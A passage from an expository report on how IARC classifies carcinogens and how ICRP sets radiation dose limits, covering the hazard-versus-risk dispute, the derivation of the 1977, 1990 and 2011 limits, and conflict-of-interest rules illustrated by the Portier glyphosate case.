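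Since the merger, the Group 3 label no longer separates agents that have passed thorough tests from agents that nobody has studied. Smith and Perfetti (2019) argued from a random sample that about a quarter of Group 3 chemicals fit better in Group 4. As a partial substitute for Group 4, the Preamble lets a Working Group add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. To qualify, the agent needs evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity in both humans and animals, or in animals together with strong negative results from mechanistic tests. Caprolactam might not qualify, because it damaged chromosomes in human blood cells in the laboratory. The sentence is optional, and it is lost when people quote only the group number. Coffee drinking is in Group 3, although IARC lists it with evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity for five cancers.

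### Strength of evidence and size of risk

The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. According to the Preamble, "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, so Group 2A does not correspond to any particular probability.

Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1. When a Working Group put processed meat there in 2015, some newspapers reported that bacon was as bad as smoking. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, an interview with a member of the Working Group, compares the risks. Each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, about one hot dog, is associated with an 18 per cent higher risk of colorectal cancer. An increase of that size would take an average lifetime risk of 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 20. Worldwide,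 researchers attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

Red meat shows the difference between evidence and risk even more clearly, because an agent in a lower group may cause more deaths than one in a higher group. The same Working Group put red meat in Group 2A, one step below processed meat, based on limited evidence from observational studies and strong mechanistic evidence, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026). IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015) reports that diets high in red meat could cause 50,000 cancer deaths a year if the association is causal.

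### The dispute over hazard-only classification

Some toxicologists think a scheme with these properties does more harm than good. Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, object that IARC can put agents in the same group even if the doses needed to cause cancer differ by a factor of ten million. They use processed meat and mustard gas, which are both in Group 1, to argue that an agent's group doesn't show whether people should avoid it completely or only limit their exposure. One of the ten authors worked for Syngenta, which manufactures atrazine. The others were academics and consultants, several of them retired from the EPA.

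They trace the scheme to a belief, common in the 1970s, that chemicals divide into carcinogens and non-carcinogens and that society could eliminate the carcinogens. Animal tests undermined that belief. Laboratories gave rodents the highest dose they could tolerate, and about half of all chemicals tested produced tumours. So did about 60 per cent of the medicines tested, although regulators judged those medicines safe for people. Very high doses can overwhelm the body's repair and disposal systems, which ordinary exposure does not, so a tumour in a heavily dosed rat may be weak evidence of the risk to a person exposed to traces of the same chemical.

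Boobis and colleagues also say that after a classification, the public becomes alarmed, companies withdraw useful products, and researchers spend money on chemicals that regulators already have under control. European pesticide law bars products in the top categories of the EU's own hazard scheme, regardless of how large the risk is. That scheme borrows IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited". Boobis and colleagues would prefer an assessment that covers dose, mechanism and exposure together. The EPA's guidelines, for example, allow it to describe a chemical as likely to be carcinogenic above a certain dose and not likely below it.

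A year earlier, more than 100 scientists, many of them former Working Group members, had signed a defence of IARC (Pearce, Blair and colleagues, 2015, in *IARC Monographs*). Pearce, who later led a subgroup at Meeting 140, and his colleagues were mainly answering the charge that IARC finds carcinogens too readily. Of the 970 agents that Working Groups had considered by then, 52 per cent were in Group 3 and fewer than one in five were in Group 1 or 2A. No Working Group had reversed another's Group 1 classification, even in a recent review of all the agents in that group. Pearce and colleagues defended animal tests on the grounds that they can reveal a danger before large numbers of people are exposed, and that results in animals and humans often agree. They regarded hazard identification as one step in a longer process, because estimating the size of a risk also requires data on how cancer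 rises with exposure.

The figures support this defence less than they seem to. A large Group 3 shows that evidence is often missing, but it doesn't show whether Working Groups judge the available evidence too generously. The top three groups together have also grown from 466 agents in 2015 to 562, while Group 3 had shrunk slightly by 2021. IARC prefers to review agents with plenty of evidence, which could explain this shift without any change in standards. The record of Group 1 is more persuasive, but the reviewers were themselves Working Groups applying IARC's rules, and the record doesn't cover mistakes in Groups 2A and 2B.

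Boobis and colleagues also overstate some of their case. Amitrole's move to Group 3 contradicts their claim that IARC's warning flags are never removed. Their complaint about tumours irrelevant to people is partly out of date, since the combination table lets a Working Group discount them. Their objection about dose still holds, because the table has no way to show that a chemical causes cancer by a mechanism that operates in people only at very high doses.

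Boobis and colleagues are right on their central point that a regulator cannot decide whether to ban a product, or a shopper whether to stop eating ham, from a group number alone. IARC does not deny this, and its Preamble states that its evaluations are only one part of the information needed for decisions. But the Preamble also states that identifying a hazard should trigger some protective action, either directly or through a risk assessment. The word "directly" gives some support to the practice that Boobis and colleagues criticize, in which a law restricts a hazard without estimating the risk, though lawmakers still choose whether to write their rules that way.

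The critics' proposed replacement would need data that often do not exist, such as exposure levels in many populations. In 2025, IARC placed cytomegalovirus, a common virus, in Group 2B on limited evidence linking it to childhood leukaemia. Pasqual and colleagues report that infection was so rare among the newborns studied that the results were imprecise. Such data cannot support a reliable estimate of risk, but the possible hazard is still worth knowing about. Boobis and colleagues accept that hazard classification could serve as an early warning if it were fast and openly preliminary.

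In a later exchange, they conceded that IARC's scheme may have some value for poorly tested chemicals and lifestyle factors, but did not want it applied to "data-rich compounds that require regulatory approval". Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* points out that they did not say who would decide which compounds are data-rich. That decision matters most for pesticides, where companies supply much of the data and regulators have usually reached a view before IARC begins. Excluding pesticides would avoid conflicting conclusions but remove an independent check on the regulators.

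IARC could reduce the confusion and keep its classifications by publishing a figure for how risk rises with exposure beside each group number, or stating that none exists. Working Groups may already describe this relationship, and the 2015 group had such a figure for processed meat. This would give readers some idea of scale, but it would not help with vinclozolin, for which the human studies show no clear effect to measure.

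## How ICRP gets from evidence to a dose limit

ICRP set its current limit for workers, 20 millisieverts a year averaged over five years, in 1990. It estimated the harm that workers would suffer at each of four possible limits, then judged how much harm was barely tolerable. New data can correct the estimates, but ICRP would still have to judge how much harm to tolerate.

### Who drafts, reviews and approves

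An ICRP Task Group combines committee members with outside specialists and normally writes a single report. ICRP (2026) lists 31 Task Groups active at the end of 2025, on subjects ranging from the protection of astronauts to radioactive diagnostic drugs in pregnancy. The committee responsible for the subject reviews the draft. ICRP also sends most drafts to several organisations and individual experts for criticism, and posts every draft on its website for public comment. The Main Commission, which consists of the Chair and up to twelve other members, makes the final decision.

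ICRP first invited public comment in the late 1980s, on the draft of its 1990 recommendations. Consultations became routine from about 1999, when the internet made them practical, and ICRP now requires one for every report in its journal, *Annals of the ICRP*. Outsiders can object to an ICRP draft before it is final, whereas IARC keeps its drafts confidential. Consultation takes time, and the 2007 general recommendations took eight years of discussion and two rounds of public comment.

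ICRP's general recommendations describe the whole system of radiation protection, including the dose limits. The last three sets date from 1977, 1990 and 2007. For these documents the layers of internal review overlap. According to the *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), the drafting group consisted of the Commission's chairman and vice-chairman, the chairmen of the four committees, an emeritus member and the scientific secretary. The Commission that adopted the text included most of the people who had written it. A similar group, made up of the Chair, the Vice-chair, all four committee chairs and the Scientific Secretary, is coordinating the drafting of the next set. People who approve their own work may miss its mistakes, so these documents depend more than others on the public consultation for an outside check.

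### Where the evidence comes from

ICRP relies on other bodies for much of its science. The most important is the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which reviews published research on radiation doses and their effects but does not recommend limits. ICRP's Committee 1, which covers radiation effects, considers UNSCEAR's reports alongside other research and advises the Main Commission on the size of the risk. For example, according to ICRP's *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting* (1978), the 1977 risk figures were based on Committee 1's advice and agreed with UNSCEAR's latest report.

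The main evidence on cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have estimated individual doses for tens of thousands of survivors and recorded their deaths since 1950. They compare cancer rates at higher and lower doses to estimate how much the risk rises with each sievert.

The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost instantly, and many received far more than a worker does in a year. ICRP acknowledged in 1990 that there was little direct evidence of harm at or below its limits. It estimates the risk at these lower doses by assuming that risk stays proportional to dose, which scientists still dispute. In its 1990 estimate, ICRP also halved the risk per unit of dose, because a dose spread over time seemed to cause less cancer than the same dose received at once.

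These scientific judgements also involve values. ICRP explained that it avoided both the most pessimistic and the most optimistic readings of the data and chose estimates unlikely to understate the harm. Most people would probably share this preference for overestimating the risk rather than underestimating it, but ICRP builds it into the calculation before anyone has discussed what risk is tolerable.

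Radiation burns and cataracts are tissue reactions, which *Preventing tissue reactions* (Vaillant, Ainsbury and colleagues, 2025) describes as injuries with a threshold dose. A dose limit below the threshold should prevent them. But ICRP assumes that any dose carries some risk of cancer, so a limit can only reduce the number of cases, and somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

ICRP needs a common scale for doses that reach different parts of the body, so it estimates the risk organ by organ. In 1990 it attributed 1.1 percentage points of its total risk of 5 per cent per sievert to the stomach, 0.85 each to the lung and the colon, 0.5 to the bone marrow and 0.02 to the skin. ICRP gives each organ a weight that reflects its share of the total harm, then multiplies the organ's dose by that weight. The sum of these weighted doses is the effective dose, in sieverts, and the main dose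 limits apply to it.

### The 1977 limit and the comparison with safe industries

The earliest limits protected workers from visible injuries. By 1958 ICRP had reduced the annual limit for workers to the equivalent of 50 millisieverts, about a ninth of its 1934 level, and had begun to consider cancer and hereditary harm. In 1977 ICRP kept this limit and tested it against a numerical estimate of risk.

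ICRP then put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 100 per sievert. Its benchmark was industries with good safety records, where work killed on average no more than 1 in 10,000 employees a year. Each year at the full limit of 50 millisieverts would have added 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, to a worker's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, which was five times the benchmark. But records from large groups of workers showed that the average dose was about 5 millisieverts, a tenth of the limit. At that dose the added risk was about 1 in 20,000, half the benchmark.

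The argument held only while most workers' doses stayed far below the limit. ICRP warned at the time that the average risk would rise if employers planned for many workers to receive doses close to the limit.

By 1990 ICRP had lost confidence in the comparison with other industries. Safety standards in those industries differed between countries and changed over time. The death rates were averages over whole industries, whereas a dose limit has to protect each individual. The comparison also ignored non-fatal injuries and illness. ICRP thought that including them would have made the limit less strict, because ordinary work causes many more non-fatal injuries than radiation does. Finally, ICRP saw little reason to believe that society expects the same standard of safety in every industry. This last objection is the most serious, because ICRP had assumed that the risks tolerated in other industries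 were acceptable for radiation workers, and better accident statistics could not justify that assumption.

### The 1990 limit and the choice of a tolerable risk

Meanwhile the estimated risk had risen, partly because researchers had followed the bomb survivors for longer and recalculated their doses. ICRP had also changed how it projected risk into old age. For every cancer except leukaemia, it now assumed that radiation multiplies a person's ordinary cancer risk, which climbs steeply with age. The new estimate for fatal cancer was 4 per cent per sievert for workers, four times the 1977 figure. For the whole population it was 5 per cent, because of the different mix of ages.

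ICRP tested four possible annual limits. For each, it calculated the consequences for a worker who received the full dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Annual dose | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate lifetime dose | 0.5 Sv | 1.0 Sv | 1.4 Sv | 2.4 Sv |
| Probability of death from a radiation-induced cancer | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Total harm, including non-fatal cancer and hereditary effects | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
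| Average loss of life expectancy at age 18 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

Readers can check the second column by hand. One year at 20 millisieverts gives a worker a risk of 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 8 in 10,000, of dying from that exposure at some point in the rest of their life. (ICRP's round figure of 5 per cent for the whole population would make it 1 in 1,000.) Over a 47-year career, the total is 47 × 0.0008, or about 3.8 per cent. ICRP's own calculation, which follows the risk age by age, gives the 3.6 per cent in the table, or about 1 in 28. Each of those deaths would shorten a life by about 13 years, and 13 years multiplied by 3.6 per cent gives the average loss of about half a year. ICRP expected the deaths to peak at age 68 or 78, depending on how it projected the risk.

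In the row for total harm, an illness counts as a fraction of a death. ICRP weighted each non-fatal cancer by the proportion of cases of that type that are fatal, so a non-fatal leukaemia counted as 0.99 of a death and a non-fatal skin cancer as 0.01. The proportions are medical facts, but ICRP chose to use them to measure how bad it is to survive a cancer.

ICRP defined three categories of exposure to turn the table into a limit. An exposure is "unacceptable" if nobody could reasonably accept it in the normal running of an activity that society could choose to give up. It is "tolerable" if it is unwelcome but people can reasonably put up with it, and "acceptable" if it needs no further reduction because protection is already as good as it reasonably can be. ICRP set the dose limit at the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable, and called this approach "inevitably subjective".

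ICRP then decided that 50 millisieverts a year was probably too high. At that dose, a worker would have a more than 8 per cent chance of eventually dying because of the job and would lose more than a year of life expectancy, which many people would consider excessive. ICRP added that many radiation occupations were new and should therefore set an example. It concluded that the dose over a full working life should not exceed about 1 sievert, or roughly 20 millisieverts a year over 47 years.

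ICRP argues more persuasively against a limit of 50 millisieverts a year than for one of 20. In the passage that sets the limit, it gives specific reasons for rejecting 50, the highest value it tested, but none for preferring 20 to 10 or 30. The conclusion also depends on which consequences a panel weighs most. ICRP noted that even at 50, the change in a worker's chance of dying at any given age was small compared with the difference between men and women. A panel that gave most weight to this comparison could have used the same data to defend the old limit.

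Between 1977 and 1990, the estimated risk per sievert rose fourfold, but ICRP reduced the limit by a factor of only two and a half. On the estimates current at the time, a year at the limit carried a risk of 5 in 10,000 in 1977 and 8 in 10,000 in 1990. Keeping the earlier level of risk would have required a limit of 12.5 millisieverts. The difference is not an error, because ICRP no longer regarded the 1977 method as satisfactory and did not use it for guidance, but it shows that the limit cannot be predicted from the estimated risk per sievert alone.

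The inputs to the worker limit therefore differ in kind.

| Input | Value in 1990 | Finding or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal cancer risk for workers | 4% per sievert | Scientific estimate, extrapolated from higher doses |
| Life lost per fatal cancer | About 13 years | Scientific estimate; an alternative model gives almost 20 years |
| Non-fatal cancer, expressed as equivalent deaths | 0.8% per sievert | Scientific estimate combined with a value judgement about illness and death |
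| Length of exposure | 47 years at the full limit | Assumption chosen to test the worst regular case |
| Highest tolerable lifetime dose | About 1 sievert | Value judgement |
| Averaging period | 5 years | Practical judgement about how employers would use it |

ICRP chose the averaging period separately. It considered limiting only lifetime dose, but this would have let an employer use up a worker's allowance early, in the hope of smaller doses later. It would also have raised the question of what to do with workers who reached their total in mid-career. A strict annual limit avoided these problems but was inflexible. ICRP compromised on 100 millisieverts over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. If a worker exceeds the limit, ICRP recommends thoroughly examining the workplace and its protective measures, and sees no need to restrict or penalize the worker.

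ICRP conceded that other societies might judge the same risks differently, but it preferred that countries respond by controlling particular sources of radiation more strictly and keep the limits uniform. A uniform limit is easier to understand and compare, but it means that the value judgement of about a dozen experts applies very widely. Others could object during the consultation on the draft, though the decision remained with the Commission.

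### The limit for the public

ICRP found it harder to say at what point the consequences became unacceptable for members of the public. It calculated the effects of lifelong exposure to between 1 and 5 millisieverts a year and found that the results offered "no easy basis for a judgement". They suggested a limit not much above 1 millisievert a year, but even at 5 millisieverts a year the effect on death rates at each age was very small.

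It therefore turned to natural radiation, which everyone receives from space, the ground and their own bodies. Excluding radon, a radioactive gas whose level varies greatly between buildings, the natural dose is about 1 millisievert a year. At high altitudes and in some geological areas it is at least twice that. ICRP reasoned that natural radiation may not be harmless, but that people can hardly call these differences unacceptable. An extra millisievert from human activities is no larger than these differences, so ICRP chose 1 millisievert a year as the limit. At 5 per cent per sievert, each year at the limit adds a risk of 5 in 100,000, a sixteenth of the risk for a worker at the worker limit. Seventy years at the limit would add a risk of about 1 in 300.

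The comparison with natural radiation gives people a familiar scale, but it is a weak justification. People who live near a nuclear plant may have had no say in the dose they receive from it, unlike a family that chooses to move to the mountains. In 1977 ICRP wrote that differences in natural radiation gave no more reason to change the acceptable level of man-made exposure than differences in other natural risks did. By 1990 it had changed its view of whether the comparison was relevant to a value judgement, although the physics of background radiation was the same.

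The public limit covers only doses from deliberate activities, such as running a reactor or disposing of radioactive waste. It excludes radon in homes, because the only way to reduce that dose is to alter the house or how its occupants live. Some people receive more from radon at home than ICRP would permit at work. The limit also excludes accidents, because a fixed limit could force authorities into measures, such as a long evacuation, that do more harm than the radiation. Patients have no dose limit either, because they benefit directly from the X-ray or treatment and a limit could deprive them of care they need.

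Pregnant workers fall between the two groups. In 1990 ICRP wanted an unborn child to be protected roughly as well as a member of the public. It recommended that, once a worker had declared her pregnancy, the dose to the surface of her abdomen be limited to 2 millisieverts for the rest of the pregnancy.

### The duties that apply below the limits

ICRP's system has two requirements besides keeping doses below the limit. *Justification* requires that an activity involving radiation do more good than harm. *Optimisation* requires those in charge to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. If a hospital could cheaply cut a radiographer's dose from 4 millisieverts to 2, it should do so, even though both doses are well below the limit of 20.

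ICRP gave optimisation a mathematical form in 1977. The net benefit B of an activity is

B = V − (P + X + Y)

where V is the gross benefit, P the basic cost of production, X the cost of protection and Y the cost of the remaining harm from radiation. Better protection raises X and lowers Y, while V and P stay the same. The best level of protection is therefore the one at which a further small reduction in dose would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevents. If S is the collective dose, the sum of everyone's individual doses, this point satisfies

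dX/dS = −dY/dS

Suppose that new shielding would reduce each of 500 workers' doses by 2 millisieverts a year. The collective dose would fall by 1 person-sievert a year, which at the 1990 coefficient corresponds to 0.04 fatal cancers. The shielding is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the value of preventing that harm. Putting a price on the harm requires a value judgement, in addition to the risk estimate.

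Optimisation could not replace the limits, because the formula adds up costs and benefits without accounting for who receives them. The cheapest arrangement might give a few maintenance workers very high doses while everyone else benefited, and a limit prevents this whatever the total.

A *dose constraint* is a separate upper bound that applies to a single source of radiation or a broad class of work. National authorities or local managers usually set it, drawing on the doses that well-run workplaces achieve. Constraints matter because several sources may expose the same person. If three plants each gave a neighbour 0.9 millisieverts a year, each plant would keep within the public limit, but the neighbour's total of 2.7 millisieverts would exceed it.

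These duties have done more than the limits to reduce exposure. Until the 1950s, many organisations treated compliance with the limits as sufficient and seldom acted on ICRP's advice to keep doses as low as possible. ICRP reported in 1990 that the later emphasis on optimisation had substantially reduced individual doses and left few situations in which the limits played a major role. Medicine had lagged behind, and patients' doses from similar X-ray examinations could differ by a factor of up to 100. Simple, cheap measures could have reduced many of these doses without losing diagnostic information.

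### Why the limits stayed in 2007 and the eye limit fell in 2011

In 2007 ICRP replaced the 1990 recommendations but kept their limits on effective dose. ICRP explained that estimates of cancer risk had not changed appreciably in 16 years, while the estimated risk of hereditary effects had fallen. It also wanted to keep national and international rules stable. In an earlier consultation draft, ICRP had proposed keeping the limits and noted that nearly all countries had written them into law.

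ICRP also aimed for stability in 1990, when it wrote that frequent changes would only cause confusion. Changing a limit therefore requires a stronger case than choosing one. In 2007 the lower estimate of hereditary risk might have supported a slightly higher limit, but ICRP did not change it. A limit is the highest dose considered tolerable, and most workers receive well below it, so small changes in the science give little reason to move it.

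The limit for the lens of the eye has changed more often, because it depends on a threshold for injury. The lens does not count towards effective dose, so it needs a separate limit. In 1977 ICRP set this at 300 millisieverts a year, believing that 15 sieverts over a working life would not impair vision. Committee 1 then reviewed the human data and found that this total might cause small opacities that could later worsen without further exposure. ICRP halved the limit to 150 millisieverts a year in 1980 and kept it there in 1990 and 2007.

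Later studies, including some with longer follow-up, linked cataracts to much lower doses. In an April 2011 statement, ICRP lowered its estimate of the threshold to 0.5 gray. The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs; for X-rays, one gray to the lens counts as one sievert. A worker at the old limit of 150 millisieverts a year could have reached this threshold in just over three years. ICRP reduced the limit to 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The change mattered particularly to doctors who use X-rays to guide instruments through blood vessels, because they stand close to the patient and scattered radiation can reach their eyes.

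ICRP had little choice but to lower the limit, since the new evidence showed that the old one did not prevent the injury it was meant to prevent. But the new limit of 20 millisieverts a year does not follow strictly from the threshold. A worker who received that dose every year would reach the threshold of 0.5 gray after 25 years, well before the end of the 47-year career that ICRP assumed in 1990. Few people receive the full limit every year, so workers are probably better protected than this calculation suggests.

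### The revision under way

ICRP is revising the whole system. It began in 2021 with a paper about which parts most needed review, and about 1,500 people from 100 countries took part in a digital workshop on the subject. ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation* divides the work into three phases: identifying the topics, developing them in Task Groups, and combining the results in a document that will replace the 2007 recommendations. The first phase is essentially complete. ICRP also wants the new system to be easier to understand and use.

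Several ICRP Task Groups are re-examining inputs to the dose limits. One covers how to infer risk at low doses, another how to calculate total harm from cancer, and a third the effects of radiation on the heart and blood vessels. Task Group 114 is studying what "tolerable" and "reasonable" should mean. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) treats both ideas as central to putting the system into practice. ICRP's Chair, Werner Rühm, and other members of the Main Commission co-wrote the paper, so some of the people who will approve the next limits are already debating these value judgements in public.

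The limits are also under discussion. ICRP (2026) mentions a Working Party on Dose Limits in its summary of an April 2026 Committee 1 meeting, and expects one draft Task Group report to reach critical reviewers only in 2027. The Main Commission set up a working party in 2024 to consider how to assemble the new general recommendations, and has since created a Strategic Planning Group to coordinate the drafting. ICRP aims to publish the recommendations around 2030, about 23 years after the last set and 40 years after it chose the present limits for workers and the public.

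## Who may sit: conflict-of-interest rules at IARC and ICRP

IARC and ICRP both need experts, many of whom have an employer, a client or a reputation that the outcome could affect. IARC keeps people with a conflict of interest out of the evaluation but lets a few join the discussion. ICRP's members serve for years and withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest.

### What IARC asks participants to declare

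Before IARC invites anyone to a meeting, that person completes the World Health Organization's Declaration of Interests form. IARC's own staff also complete it. According to IARC, participants report financial interests, employment and consulting, including any pay for serving as an expert witness. They also report research funding, whether paid to them or their institution, and nonfinancial interests, such as public statements and positions on the subject of the meeting.

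The declaration form used to concentrate on business ties. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2004), an article by IARC staff, describes a form that covered links between commercial entities and the expert or the expert's department, and explains how IARC weighed the answers. Under the WHO rules, a conflict can be merely "apparent", meaning that the interest might not sway the expert but could lead others to question the expert's objectivity. Expected future money can create a conflict, while an interest that ended long enough ago no longer matters. If a company funds the expert's institution, IARC considers how much it pays, whether the institution depends on the money, and whether any of it supports the expert's own research. A toxicologist might therefore qualify if a pesticide manufacturer gives a small grant to another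 department at the same university, but probably would not if the toxicologist's own laboratory depends on that company's money.

IARC decides whether a declared interest should limit a participant's role. About two months before the meeting, it posts a list of participants that summarizes each person's interests. Participants update their declarations on the first day. IARC discloses the relevant interests to everyone at the meeting and prints them in the published volume.

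Under the 2019 Preamble, Working Group members also must not do paid consulting on the agents under review until the full volume is published. Recent volumes have taken more than a year to publish, so this is a real sacrifice for people whose travel expenses are all that IARC pays.

### The five kinds of participant

Once IARC has assessed the forms, each person attends in one of five capacities.

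| Participant | Who they are | Drafting | Discussion | Grading and classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group members | Experts chosen for their knowledge and lack of conflicts | Yes | Yes | Yes, and only they may serve as chairs |
| Invited Specialists | Experts with critical knowledge and a conflict of interest | Only the section on exposure | Yes | No |
| Representatives of health agencies | People sent by national or international agencies | No | When a chair invites them | No |
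| Observers | Scientists from organisations with an interest in the outcome | No | When a chair invites them | No |
| IARC Secretariat | IARC's scientific staff | When a chair asks them | Yes | Only to explain the Preamble |

The Invited Specialist was a new category when Cogliano and colleagues described it in 2004. Companies were sponsoring many of the studies that IARC reviews, and some researchers had long received such funding. IARC wanted both the best-qualified experts and evaluations whose impartiality nobody could question. Cogliano and colleagues believed the new category achieved both aims, because experts with conflicts of interest could answer questions while others wrote the text and made the evaluation.

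The rule achieves the second aim only in part. The Preamble says that an Invited Specialist's conflict warrants exclusion from "developing or influencing" the evaluations, yet a specialist may speak in the subgroups and the plenary without an invitation from the chair. In 2004 specialists could also review the members' drafts, including those on cancer. An expert who talks for a week to the people doing the grading will influence them if the arguments are good. The rule protects the evaluations mainly because the specialist has to persuade people who have no such conflict and can ask for the evidence.

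Observers report back to the organisations that sent them. Cogliano and colleagues thought observers could also help ensure that the group considered every published study and scientific point of view. IARC tries to balance the constituencies that observers come from, but it admitted that this was difficult because some organisations can more easily afford to send a scientist to Lyon for a week.

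### Christopher Portier and the glyphosate meeting

The best-known test of these rules involves Christopher Portier, a biostatistician and former US government scientist. At a meeting in March 2015, an IARC Working Group put glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. Portier was involved before, during and after the meeting, and a different rule applied each time.

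| Date | Portier's role | Rule that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Chair of the Advisory Group on priorities for 2015 to 2019 | Advisory Groups recommend agents, but IARC chooses which ones to review |
| March 2015 | Invited Specialist at the glyphosate meeting, while working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund | He could join discussions but could not draft text on cancer data or take part in the evaluation |
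| From about April 2015 | Paid consultant, and later expert witness, for lawyers suing Monsanto | None that IARC could enforce, because his role had ended |

The critics' main charge was that lawyers had paid Portier to steer IARC towards its verdict. In December 2017 three members of the US House of Representatives, led by Lamar Smith, sent IARC allegations about him and described him as the former chair of a "glyphosate Advisory Group". IARC's Director, Christopher Wild, replied by letter that no such group had existed (IARC, 2018). Portier had chaired a group of 21 members from 13 countries that recommended more than 80 agents for evaluation, including glyphosate. IARC's staff then selected the five agents for the 2015 meeting.

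Wild wrote that IARC knew of no contract between Portier and any lawyers over glyphosate at the time of the meeting. IARC did know about his job at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, so it made him an Invited Specialist and published the conflict on its website. No one at the meeting, including the 16 Working Group members, the EPA's representative and the Observer from Monsanto, reported any attempt by Portier to exert undue influence.

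The fullest account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that interviewed Portier in October 2017 and saw the contract. The meeting ended on 10 March 2015, and Portier estimated that a Louisiana law firm contacted him around 26 March. On 29 March it sent him two draft contracts, one about glyphosate and one about another agent that IARC had reviewed earlier, and he signed them in early April. The firm paid him a $5,000 retainer and $450 an hour. He billed less than $2,000 in 2015 and less than $12,000 in 2016. He did most of the work in 2017, when he wrote a 250-page expert report, and by June of that year the total had reached about $160,000.

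Corporate Europe Observatory openly says that it wrote in Portier's defence because he had helped with its own work on glyphosate, so it is not a neutral source. Portier also told the group that he had made a mistake about the start of his contracts when Monsanto's lawyers questioned him under oath. But the dates on the drafts support his account, and so does Thomas Sorahan, Monsanto's Observer, who had every reason to complain. Four days after the meeting, Sorahan told the company that in his opinion the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines. On this evidence, the charge that lawyers had bought Portier's contribution to the meeting looks unfounded.

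The critics have a stronger case about Portier's later failures to disclose the contract. In November 2015 he organised an open letter about glyphosate to the European Commissioner for Health, with 96 signatories, that did not mention it. He told Commission officials about the contract a few days later and disclosed it in a scientific journal in March 2016, but left it out again when he wrote to EPA officials that May. Portier said he had seen no need to mention it because he was writing as a private citizen and the lawyers were not paying for those letters. David Zaruk, who writes a blog called *The Risk-Monger*, replied under the article that such an experienced regulatory scientist must have known better. Corporate Europe Observatory itself concedes that he should have disclosed the contract in the open letter.

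IARC told the congressmen that it could not be responsible for Portier's later activities because it had no official relationship with him through which to influence them. That is a fair answer about Portier, but the rules have a gap. A classification can lead to lawsuits, which make anyone who attended the meeting valuable to lawyers on either side. Participants declare their interests on the first day of the meeting, so a declaration cannot include an offer that arrives two weeks after the meeting ends. The 2019 Preamble's restriction on paid consulting would not have covered Portier's contract either, because it applies only to Working Group members. IARC could easily extend the restriction to Invited Specialists, although it would have few ways to enforce it after the meeting.

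The case also shows that IARC treats some non-industry ties as conflicts of interest. It excluded Portier from the evaluation because he worked part-time for an environmental charity, an interest that the 2004 wording on commercial interests might not have covered. Corporate Europe Observatory has urged the European Food Safety Authority since 2013 to adopt the same arrangement for its own panels.

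### Researchers who assess their own field

A scientist can have a non-financial stake in a classification. If a Working Group relies on a scientist's study to classify a chemical, that scientist's standing rises, and the next grant may be easier to win. Joseph McLaughlin and five other epidemiologists criticized this "careerism", arguing that many members have a vested interest in promoting their own results. They wanted IARC to recruit experienced investigators with no professional investment in the topic.

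Wild and Cogliano (2011) replied on IARC's behalf in *A plea on behalf of expert evaluation and the experts involved*. They argued that ambition is nearly universal, and that calling it a conflict of interest could distract people from two more serious problems, experts who take money from interested parties and organisations that hide who funds them. Most senior scientists, they wrote, have made their names on many topics and do not depend on a single result. More than 1,200 scientists from over 50 countries had served on Working Groups since 1971. They wrote that members rarely pressed their own research too hard, and that the discussion corrected those who did. They also thought that a group of outsiders would have less expertise and create other opportunities for careerism.

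In *IARC's plea for traditional 'expert' working groups*, Erren (2011) mainly objected that Wild and Cogliano had not convincingly answered what mix of scientists would be best at finding, challenging and weighing the evidence. Senior scientists may have studied many topics, but IARC selects most of them because of their work on the suspected carcinogen under review. The Preamble then in force said that members had generally published "significant research" on the carcinogenicity of the agents. The current version drops "significant" and adds research on exposure, which widens the pool slightly.

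In their later defence of IARC, Pearce and colleagues pointed out that most meetings cover several agents, so only a minority of the members will have studied any one agent. The other members can challenge those specialists, who can in turn answer technical questions about a study's methods. This argument is stronger for the plenary than for the subgroups. The few epidemiologists who propose the grade for human evidence may include the lead investigator of the most important study, and the plenary starts from their proposal.

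IARC has someone unconnected with a study lead the discussion of it, but the study's author may still speak and take part in the grading. IARC treats other interests much more strictly. Someone who has campaigned publicly against a chemical must declare it and may lose the right to evaluate, yet IARC looks for experts who have published several papers linking the same chemical to cancer. The practical reason is that IARC can usually find an epidemiologist who does not work for the manufacturer, but it may struggle to find one who understands the studies and has never published in the field.

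As another remedy, Cogliano and colleagues had suggested identifying the pivotal scientific questions before the meeting and recruiting people from every side of them. Their example was 1,3-butadiene, an industrial chemical. In 1995 one set of researchers concluded from mechanistic data that it was a human carcinogen, while others concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer at the levels people would encounter in the environment or at work. A Working Group from only one side could have passed every check for financial conflicts and still been badly unbalanced. Identifying the pivotal questions early would also reveal less obvious interests, because a ruling on one mechanism can set a precedent for other chemicals that work in the same way. The Preamble still includes diversity of scientific views as a consideration, but IARC staff choose the members.

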